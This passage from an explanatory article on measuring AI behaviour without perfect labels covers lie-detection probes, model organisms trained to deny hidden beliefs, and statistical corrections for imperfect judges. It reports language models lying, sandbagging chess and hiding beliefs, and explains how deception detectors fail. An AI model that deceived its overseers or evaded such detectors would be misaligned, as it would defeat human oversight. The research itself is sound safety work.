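The evidence for the revised labels is limited. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 53 of 65 examples, with agreement ranging from 6 of 10 in deception games to 10 of 10 for sycophancy. The published comparison includes no self-sycophancy cases, although the review changed many of those labels. GPT-5 was instructed not to infer intent and to look for conflicts between the model's statements and the evidence, so the labels can't distinguish strategic deception from other kinds. Hopkins and colleagues say they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

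They used the data to train Google's Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. The researchers trained each detector on half of the lie types and tested it on the other half. They report AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC used earlier for reviewers' scores. Here it is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the lie types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than when the researchers only prompted the same models to look for lies.

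### Bad detectors or bad labels

A low score on new lie types could mean that the detectors learned the wrong thing, that the labels mark the wrong thing, or both. Suppose a detector ranks every real lie above every honest reply, but some labels are wrong at random. Its expected score is

AUROC = 1 − (x + y) / 2

where x is the share of labelled lies that are really honest, and y is the share of replies labelled honest that are really lies.

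A new category might have 500 replies labelled as lies and 500 correctly labelled honest. If half of the "lies" came from models that believed what they said, then x is 50%, y is zero, and a perfect detector scores 0.75. A mediocre detector could get the same score with perfect labels. If only a fifth of the "lies" were honest, a perfect detector would score 0.90, so a score of 0.75 would reflect faults in both the labels and the detector.

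The score of 0.95 on familiar lie types limits how many label errors can be random, because a detector can't predict random errors in new examples. On those types, x and y can add up to at most about 10% by the formula. The score doesn't limit systematic errors in the same way, because a detector can learn to predict them. If the labels count every agreement with a user as a lie, a detector can learn to flag agreement and score close to 1 without detecting lies. It will then fail on role-play, where agreement has nothing to do with the label.

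Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor transfer, and each casts doubt on some labels. A model that followed the star may have no access to the cause of its choice, in which case its justification is a sincere mistake. A sycophantic reply may be a reflex. A model that plays a company spokesperson may believe the company's story while in the role. The pattern of transfer fits a detector that learned surface features. Training on replies that deny being able to make pictures out of text characters helped detect deliberately bad chess, which also involves claiming to be incapable, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

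Detectors can also fail when the labels are beyond dispute. Von Klinski and colleagues tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In one test, a model had to add 7 and 6 and give its answer in square brackets. The researchers supplied a correct answer in the wrong brackets and a wrong answer in the right ones. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, meaning they usually rated the wrong answer in the right brackets as more truthful. The exception gave inverted results in several other tests. The low-scoring probes had apparently learned to recognise obedience, which usually accompanies honesty in their training data.

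A new probe, trained on examples in which honesty and obedience conflict, scored a perfect 1 on this test. It also scored 0.976 at telling true answers from false ones when the model was instructed to play characters such as the flat-earther. Better training data can therefore fix some failures, though von Klinski and colleagues expect other misleading patterns to remain.

Large models did well on Hopkins's labels without special training. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98–0.99 when asked about lies. The labels must therefore follow a pattern that a capable reader can find in the transcripts. But GPT-5 had also judged those transcripts, and two language models may share a mistaken idea of what counts as a lie.

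### Models trained to hide something

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to behave badly so that they can study the behaviour. Its builders know what they trained it to do, but that isn't enough to label the behaviour as deception, because the training record doesn't show what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Training might instead have changed its belief or taught it to give the answer by reflex.

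Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Asking the models is also unreliable, because Llama 3.3 70B, the basis for many of them, falsely confessed on 31 of 160 questions about bad habits that nobody had trained into it.

Tests of lie detection also have a circularity that resembles the sceptic's regress about validating labels. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, a test's builders must already have some way of detecting the lie. They can therefore include only lies that at least one method can detect, which leaves out the hardest cases.

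The institute's team built 13 model organisms of its own from two Qwen models. Some behaved as if they knew the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When one of these translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used the feminine forms *allée* and *contente*. On new tasks of this kind, the models trained to hold a gender belief applied it 60% of the time for one Qwen version and 78% for the other. The tasks made the belief relevant but didn't require it, so even a model with a firm belief wouldn't apply it every time. This behavior is better evidence of the belief than a confession, because the belief affects work unrelated to the denial.

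The team then tested three detectors that don't read the chain of thought. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and guessing gives 0.50.

| Detector | What it uses | Lies that a prompt asked for | Lies trained into the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Internal activity during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Internal activity while the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
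| Unrelated questions | Leanings towards yes or no on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies. But the builders had discarded any run whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. The labels therefore depended on the same evidence the detector used, a problem similar to incorporation bias in medicine.

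The low scores in the table have the same two possible causes as the poor transfer in Hopkins's study. When the researchers produced the gender behaviour with a prompt instead of training, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so the training lowered the score. It may have made lies harder to detect or turned some of them into reflexes that are no longer lies.

Later results suggest that weak detectors were at least part of the problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained more elaborate probes on 163,016 transcripts. Half were honest and the rest contained a falsehood, usually one that contradicted something stated earlier in the conversation. They report that these probes work very well in the hidden-goal setting where Cooney's probes struggled. With the chain of thought removed, one probe distinguished lying denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly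 flagged 3% of the honest denials.

If the lying model had no belief that conflicted with its denial, it is unclear what the probe detected. It may have responded to a topic from the model's training. That seems less likely because the probe was trained on ordinary contradictions, but comparing two models can't rule it out.

Even a model organism that truly lies may differ from a model that learned to deceive without anyone intending it. Researchers who plant an error in a document know it is false, but training gives them much less control over what a model believes or wants. Cooney and colleagues prompted a model to behave in a certain way, then trained it on edited transcripts with the prompt removed, so the trained behaviour may still resemble prompted behaviour. They also didn't train the models to evade detectors, which a strategic deceiver might learn to do.

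How much this matters depends on what developers want from a detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that a detector can serve as one alarm among several, from a strong hope, that it can support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as that the model is at least 95% likely not to believe it has a particular goal. (The model could still have the goal without being aware of it.) An alarm can be useful even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lies. The strong hope requires knowing how often the detector misses the kind of deception that might occur in deployment, and tests on model organisms may underestimate that rate.

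## Ways to measure without a perfect standard

Even when any label could be wrong, evaluators can estimate how often the target is present and how accurate a system is, but they have to make assumptions in place of the missing standard. For example, they might assume that a panel makes mistakes at the same rate on this test as it did on an earlier one. The methods differ mainly in the assumptions they require.

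### Correcting for known error rates

The formula for judged accuracy also gives the rate at which a labeller flags items:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The safety panel, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, flagged 1.89% of its 1,000 chatbot responses. The formula gives (0.0189 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0089 / 0.89 = 0.01, which is the true rate of 1%.

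*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to automated judges. The correction still works if the share of true cases in the new test differs from the share in the data used to measure the judge's errors. A correction based on precision would not, because precision changes with that share.

The correction becomes unstable when the target is rare. Its numerator is the flagged rate minus the false-alarm rate, and for a rare target these are two small numbers of similar size, so a slight error in the assumed specificity can change the answer greatly. The table keeps the panel's sensitivity at 90% and varies the specificity the evaluator assumes.

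| Assumed specificity | Corrected unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1% |
| 99.5% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 1.0% |
| 98.5% | 0.4% |
| 98% | −0.1% |

Sensitivity matters much less here. If the evaluator assumed 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would rise only to 1.1%. If half the responses were unsafe, assuming a specificity of 98% instead of 99% would change the corrected rate by less than a percentage point.

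An evaluator would have to check about 6,000 safe responses against a better standard to estimate a specificity of 99% to within 0.25 percentage points. With 100 responses, the corrected rate would typically be off by about 1.2 points, while the uncorrected rate is typically off by 1.0. Fiedler cites earlier work in veterinary epidemiology that reached the same general conclusion, that the correction can do more harm than good.

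*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had estimated the test's specificity from 32 uninfected women, one of whom had a false positive. Correcting for the test's errors gave a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The corrected figure would have been 5.7% if that one woman had tested negative, and −1% if one more uninfected woman had tested positive.

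In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) point out that negative estimates are common and object that the basic correction treats the test's accuracy as certain. A negative estimate is still informative. Edwards and colleagues note that no true rate could produce the observed data with the assumed error rates, so, unless the result is due to chance, the assumed sensitivity or specificity must be wrong.

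The error rates must also hold for the items being measured. Fiedler's two judges, which wrongly put Gemma behind Qwen in biology, made far more mistakes on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit from about 12 points to 33.0 with one judge and 21.8 with the other. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong result, but one of the resulting 95% intervals ran from −64 to +53 points. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was only 0.09 for one judge on Gemma's answers, so every error was multiplied about elevenfold.

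### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Latent-class models estimate error rates without an outside standard. They treat the truth about each item as unknown (latent) and estimate the prevalence and error rates that best explain the labels. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an influential version in 1979. Their procedure starts with a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates as if the guess were correct. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

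A simplified example shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Three raters label the same responses, half of which are unsafe. Each rater is equally accurate on safe and unsafe responses, and their errors are unrelated. A and B agree on 74% of responses, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If a is A's accuracy, then

(2a − 1)² = (2 × 0.74 − 1) × (2 × 0.66 − 1) / (2 × 0.62 − 1) = 0.64

so a is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. (The equation also allows A to be right only 10% of the time, so the evaluator has to assume that the raters do better than chance.)

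The general method works only if the data contain at least as many independent facts as there are unknowns. Two yes-or-no tests have five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. They produce four combinations of results, but the shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply only three independent facts. Infinitely many sets of error rates fit them equally well. Adding a third test gives seven unknowns and eight combinations, which supply seven independent facts, just enough for a solution.

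In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed how to estimate error rates with only two tests by using two populations with different prevalences. Each population provides three facts, so there are six facts for six unknowns (two prevalences and four error rates). But each test must have the same error rates in both populations. A safety team might use responses to ordinary users as one population and responses to people trying to get around the safeguards as the other, but automated judges probably have different error rates on the two.

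The main objection is that latent-class models mistake shared errors for accuracy. Suppose B and C keep their accuracies but now make the same mistake on 16% of responses, instead of the 6% that chance would produce. Their agreement rises from 62% to 82%, and the calculation gives very different answers:

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are unrelated | Estimate if B and C share errors |
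|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 99% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 83% |

The best rater now ranks last. The data would not reveal this mistake, because with only three raters the model can fit the data perfectly, leaving no degrees of freedom to test the fit.

A fourth test supplies six spare facts for checking the model, but these can be a poor guide to which tests share errors. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated four medical tests, two of which shared errors among ill patients, under 504 combinations of conditions. Three standard checks detected a problem in 65–74% of the data sets, but they identified the correct pair of tests only 10–12% of the time and pointed to the two tests with unrelated errors 50–65% of the time. An analyst who followed them would often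 have corrected the wrong pair. The model also tended to overestimate the sensitivity of the tests that shared errors, by a median of 9 percentage points and by as much as 40.

Analysts can add shared errors to the model, but then they have to choose what form the sharing takes. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, cites studies in which models with different forms all fitted the data well but gave different sensitivities and specificities.

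In the method's defence, the simulation study *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* concludes that wrongly assuming independence is still much better than treating an imperfect test as a gold standard. That may often be true of medical tests that work in different ways, but the conclusion is harder to rely on for language models. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, reject the independence assumption for language models because the models share training text, benchmarks and alignment methods.

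A latent-class model that fits well may still measure the wrong thing, because it finds whatever yes-or-no property best explains the judges' agreement. If three judges all react to alarming words, each judge's estimated sensitivity may describe how well it detects those words rather than the target. The pharmacists who shared an outdated reference book agreed on every answer, so the model would estimate their error rate as zero.

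### Combining many cheap labels with a few expert ones

Prediction-powered inference keeps the experts but asks them to label only a sample. An automated judge labels everything, and the experts' sample shows how to adjust the result. Fiedler gives the formula for a refined version, PPI++:

estimate = expert rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all items − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose a chatbot has produced 100,000 responses and a judge flags 8% of them. Experts label a random 500 and find 30 unsafe, or 6%. The judge flagged 50 of those 500, or 10%, including 27 of the 30. By chance, the sample has a larger share of flagged responses than the whole set, so 6% is probably too high. The weight λ determines how much of this 2-point difference to subtract from the 6%, and it depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the experts'. Here the best value is about 0.53, which gives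 an estimate of 4.9%. Using the judge's labels makes the estimate about as precise as one from 900 expert labels alone.

PPI++ gives a useless judge a weight near zero, which leaves the experts' own rate, so it avoids the extreme instability of the Rogan-Gladen correction. Fiedler also reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan-Gladen for yes-or-no labels. However, PPI++ did not fully correct Fiedler's biology comparison, which relied on very poor judges. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 and 13.7 points instead of the true 4.8.

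The method assumes nothing about the judge's errors, but the evaluator must know each item's chance of entering the experts' sample. The chances need not be equal, which helps when the target is rare. If 1% of responses were unsafe, a random sample of 500 would contain only about five unsafe ones. The experts could instead read every flagged response and one in fifty of the rest, chosen at random, and the evaluator would count each sampled unflagged response fifty times. This also avoids the bias of having experts read only what a filter has flagged.

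The method also depends on the experts being right. If they have the safety panel's error rates and 1% of responses are truly unsafe, they will call 1.89% unsafe. The estimate will settle near that figure, and having the judge label more responses will only narrow the interval around it. Lee and colleagues' version of the Rogan-Gladen correction also inherits expert errors, because they treat human evaluation as the ground truth and assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disputes. Both methods can estimate what the experts would have said about all the items, which is often useful, but not how often the experts would have been wrong.

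### Several imperfect measurements instead of experts

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, propose doing without the expert sample. They had social scientists in mind, who often use language models to code thousands of texts and then look for relationships in the results. The method has four steps:

1. Collect at least three imperfect labels for every item, for example from different language models.
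2. Estimate each labeller's error rates from the pattern of agreement, as in a latent-class model, but let those rates vary with recorded features of the item such as its length or difficulty.
3. Convert each label into a score, (label − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate), where the label is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
4. Combine the scores and use the result in place of the missing true label.

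For a labeller with the safety panel's error rates, a flag becomes 1.11 and a pass becomes −0.01. These odd values average exactly 1 over truly unsafe responses and 0 over safe ones, so the labeller's mistakes cancel out. With three labellers, the combined score is

M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃

where M₁, M₂ and M₃ are the individual scores. If each score were exactly 0 or 1, this would be the majority vote. Egami and Shin chose this form because a small mistake in one labeller's estimated error rates then has almost no effect on the average.

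The crucial assumption is weaker than in the classic latent-class model, because labellers may share errors as long as the recorded features explain why. For example, the analysis can adjust for length if long texts confuse every model, but the method fails if all the models misread sarcasm and no recorded feature captures it. Egami and Shin suggest choosing models from different families and adding human annotators who can't see the models' labels, since people may be less accurate but make different mistakes. With four or more labellers, researchers can also check whether every group of three gives a similar answer. Passing this check doesn't prove the assumption, because all the groups could share the same error.

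In a simulation where the assumption held, the 95% intervals contained the right answer 94.8% of the time. When the researchers instead treated the majority vote of the same three labels as correct, the figure was 1.8%.

A test on real data was less favourable. It used 1,412 online complaints from China to examine whether officials were less likely to pass a complaint up to their superiors if it accused prefecture-level officials of wrongdoing. The coefficient was −1.04 with expert labels for every complaint, −0.84 with the new method, and between −1.87 and −0.39 with single language models. Across 500 resamples, the new method's 95% intervals contained the expert-label coefficient 86% of the time, compared with 15–57% for the single models and 98% for a method that used 500 expert labels.

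The new method therefore improves greatly on trusting one model, but its intervals were overconfident, probably because the models shared some errors that the recorded features missed. The comparison also treats the experts' coding as the truth, so some of the difference could come from the experts' mistakes. Egami and Shin recommend collecting expert labels when the independence assumption is in serious doubt, and show how to correct the result with even a small sample.

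### Adjudicating contested labels

Adjudication can improve the labels themselves. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had people look for factual errors in 541 chatbot responses to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. The first annotators were medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers. They judged the responses section by section, and the analysis covers 1,741 sections that contained claims. The annotators unanimously found an error in only 6 of these and disagreed about 402.

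The researchers then had GPT-5 look for errors too, and sent 834 sections to new reviewers. These included the 402 disputed sections and 389 in which only GPT-5 had found a problem. Medical experts concluded that 692 of the 834 contained an error. Fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence, put the number at 596. By the revised labels, an individual original annotator had caught only about 20% of the errors.

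Adjudication also raised GPT-5's measured precision from 2%, against the annotators' unanimous labels, to 90%. An evaluator with only the unanimous labels would have counted nearly everything GPT-5 flagged as a false alarm and rejected a useful detector.

The true rate of missed errors is less certain than these figures suggest. The researchers told the first annotators that checking citations wasn't part of their task, but adjudicators could count a false citation as an error. Adjudicators also read comments from whoever had flagged a section, while those who had passed it usually left no argument that it was correct. In 8% of the medical experts' judgments, the expert saw no error at first but changed their mind after reading the comments. When two adjudicators of the same kind reviewed the same section, medical experts agreed 81% of the time and fact-checkers 67%.

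Another danger is that reopening labels because a model disagrees with them favours that model, as in discrepant analysis. Only GPT-5's discoveries could be added to the reference. When the researchers ran GPT-5 again with the same prompt, its precision fell from 90% to about 82%, and its recall fell from 71% to 67% against the medical experts' labels. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had similar precision and a recall of 59%. Some of Gemini's apparent false alarms may have been real errors that nobody had adjudicated, so the comparison with GPT-5 isn't entirely fair.

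About 900 sections never went to adjudication because neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had given a reason to reopen them. The researchers could estimate how many errors remain in these sections by sending adjudicators a random sample. If 5% contained an error, that would add about 45 errors, and the original GPT-5 run's recall would fall from 71% to about 67%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe similar modifications of discrepant analysis in medicine, but say researchers still need to establish how much bias the modifications remove.

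### Planting errors

Evaluators can avoid much of this uncertainty by creating items whose answers they know. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested 12 AI reviewing systems on 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. A language model inserted 357 errors of four types: mathematical, numerical, citation and general. Each was subtle, clear or blatant, ranging from a slightly misquoted value to a reversed conclusion. Every paper had three altered copies, usually with four errors each, and one copy with no inserted errors.

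With the same prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found. The benchmark team's own system, Skepthical, found 71% in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. Two smaller models trained specifically on conference reviews found less than 3%. Those models might have imitated the style of human reviews well, so a test based on resemblance to human reviews could have missed this weakness.

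Planted errors work only if they resemble natural ones, and the benchmark's designers acknowledge that theirs may not. The benchmark's equal mixture of subtle, clear and blatant errors is also artificial. Suppose a reviewer catches 45% of subtle errors, 75% of clear ones and 90% of blatant ones. It would catch 70% of the errors in an equal mixture, but only 52% of natural errors if 80% of those are subtle, 15% clear and 5% blatant.

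False alarms are harder to measure than missed errors, because a real paper may already contain mistakes, and a system that criticises an undamaged copy may be right. The benchmark used panels of language models to judge some types of criticism and computer checks for others. For mathematics it used Skepthical's own checking module, so a mistake in that module could affect both Skepthical's review and the verdict on it. An independent checker would have been better. The researchers compared their procedure with a human annotator on only one paper.

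Planted errors give a good estimate of sensitivity to errors of the planted kind, but they estimate specificity less well. This limits their use for correcting the measured rate of a rare target, because that correction depends mostly on specificity. Planting errors also requires researchers to control what is true. Inserting a false number into a paper, as in the *DeepFact* study, creates a known error, but training a model to deny something may not create a known lie.

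### How wrong the labels would have to be

Evaluators who can't estimate error rates precisely can calculate a range instead. Chen and colleagues first show that if we assume nothing about the labels' accuracy, the true rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, however many models label the items and however well they agree, because the labels might have no connection with the truth. Assuming only that true cases receive at least as many flags as non-cases doesn't narrow the range, because it still allows for no connection.

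The range shrinks once the evaluator can defend a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity:

(flagged rate + minimum specificity − 1) / minimum specificity ≤ true rate ≤ flagged rate / minimum sensitivity

Negative lower limits become zero, and upper limits above 100% become 100%. Suppose the evaluator is confident that the safety panel catches at least 80% of unsafe responses and passes at least 98.5% of safe ones. The panel flagged 1.89% of responses, so the true rate is between 0.4% and 2.4%, before accounting for sampling error. The calculation holds even if labellers' errors are related.

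An evaluator can also work backwards from a claim, as with GPT-5.4-mini's low harm rate. Suppose a developer claims that fewer than 3% of responses are unsafe, and the panel labels 1.89% unsafe. The claim can be false only if the panel catches at most 1.89 / 3, or 63%, of the unsafe responses. The claim that more than 1% are unsafe is much less robust, because it could be false if the panel wrongly flagged just 1% of safe responses (a specificity of 99%).

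Keeping each model's labels separate can narrow the range. If two of four models flag an item, a vote count doesn't show which two, although some models may be much more reliable than others. When Chen and colleagues used each model's own minimum accuracy in a study of toxic language, the range was about half as wide as with vote counts. But if evaluators measured those minimum accuracies against flawed expert labels, the range can exclude the true rate.

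### Waiting for outcomes

Evaluators can also check labels against later outcomes, as with the tutoring labels and students' learning. For example, a researcher might publish a correction to a paper that an AI reviewer criticised. Evaluators have to follow up on unflagged items as carefully as flagged ones.

This check can fail badly when people act on the labels. Suppose a test correctly identifies 100 people in the early stages of a disease, and treatment stops the disease from progressing in 80 of them. Only 20 become visibly ill, so the test appears to have a precision of 20%. Similarly, if a company blocks every response that its safety filter flags, none of those responses will harm anyone, even if the filter is always right.

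A randomised trial can test whether using an AI system improves patients' health without needing a correct diagnosis for each patient. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues call this kind of benefit a test's clinical utility and distinguish it from accuracy. Researchers can let some doctors, chosen at random, see the system's diagnoses and then compare the health of their patients with that of other doctors' patients. However, the trial won't show why the system helped or failed to help, and the result may not apply to hospitals that would respond differently to the system's advice.

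### Choosing a method and reporting it

| Method | What evaluators need | What they assume | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | The labeller's sensitivity and specificity | These rates hold for the new items | Wild or negative estimates when the target is rare |
| Latent-class model | Usually three or more labels per item | Errors are unrelated once the truth is fixed | Shared errors look like accuracy |
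| Prediction-powered inference | Automated labels for everything and expert labels for a sample | The experts are right | A precise estimate of the experts' opinion |
| Egami and Shin's method | Three or more labels and features of each item | The features explain all shared errors | Biased estimates and overconfident intervals |
| Adjudication | Better-informed reviewers for contested items | Uncontested labels are mostly right | Errors that everyone missed stay in the labels |
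| Planted errors | Items with known faults | Planted faults resemble natural ones | Scores that don't carry over to real faults |
| Bounds | A minimum sensitivity and specificity | The minimums are true | A range too wide to be useful |
| Later outcomes | Follow-up of flagged and unflagged items | Acting on the label doesn't change the outcome | Successful prevention looks like a false alarm |

Several of these methods work better together. A safety team could plant 50 unsafe responses among those its reviewers read, use the share the reviewers catch to justify a minimum sensitivity, and use that minimum when calculating the bounds. It could also have specialists adjudicate a random sample of responses, then use their verdicts as the expert labels in prediction-powered inference.

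Outsiders can apply these methods only if evaluators publish enough detail. Medicine's STARD 2015 guideline asks researchers to explain why they chose the reference standard and to describe it well enough for others to repeat it. Researchers should also report how they handled unclear or missing results, whether the people applying the standard knew the new test's results, and a full table of counts comparing the test's results with the reference's. STARD-AI, a 2025 extension for diagnostic AI, adds items about datasets, the evaluation of the AI system, and bias and fairness. A study that follows these guidelines can still have a poor reference standard, but readers will be better able to recognise it.

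Reports should also give the prevalence, since precision depends on it, as Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating diagnostic AI. For automated judges, Fiedler recommends reporting whether and how the authors corrected the scores, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals. A comparison of two systems should also report whether the judge is equally accurate on both. If it is much less accurate on one, Fiedler advises against choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result. Evaluators should instead look for a more robust design where they can, and make a weaker claim.
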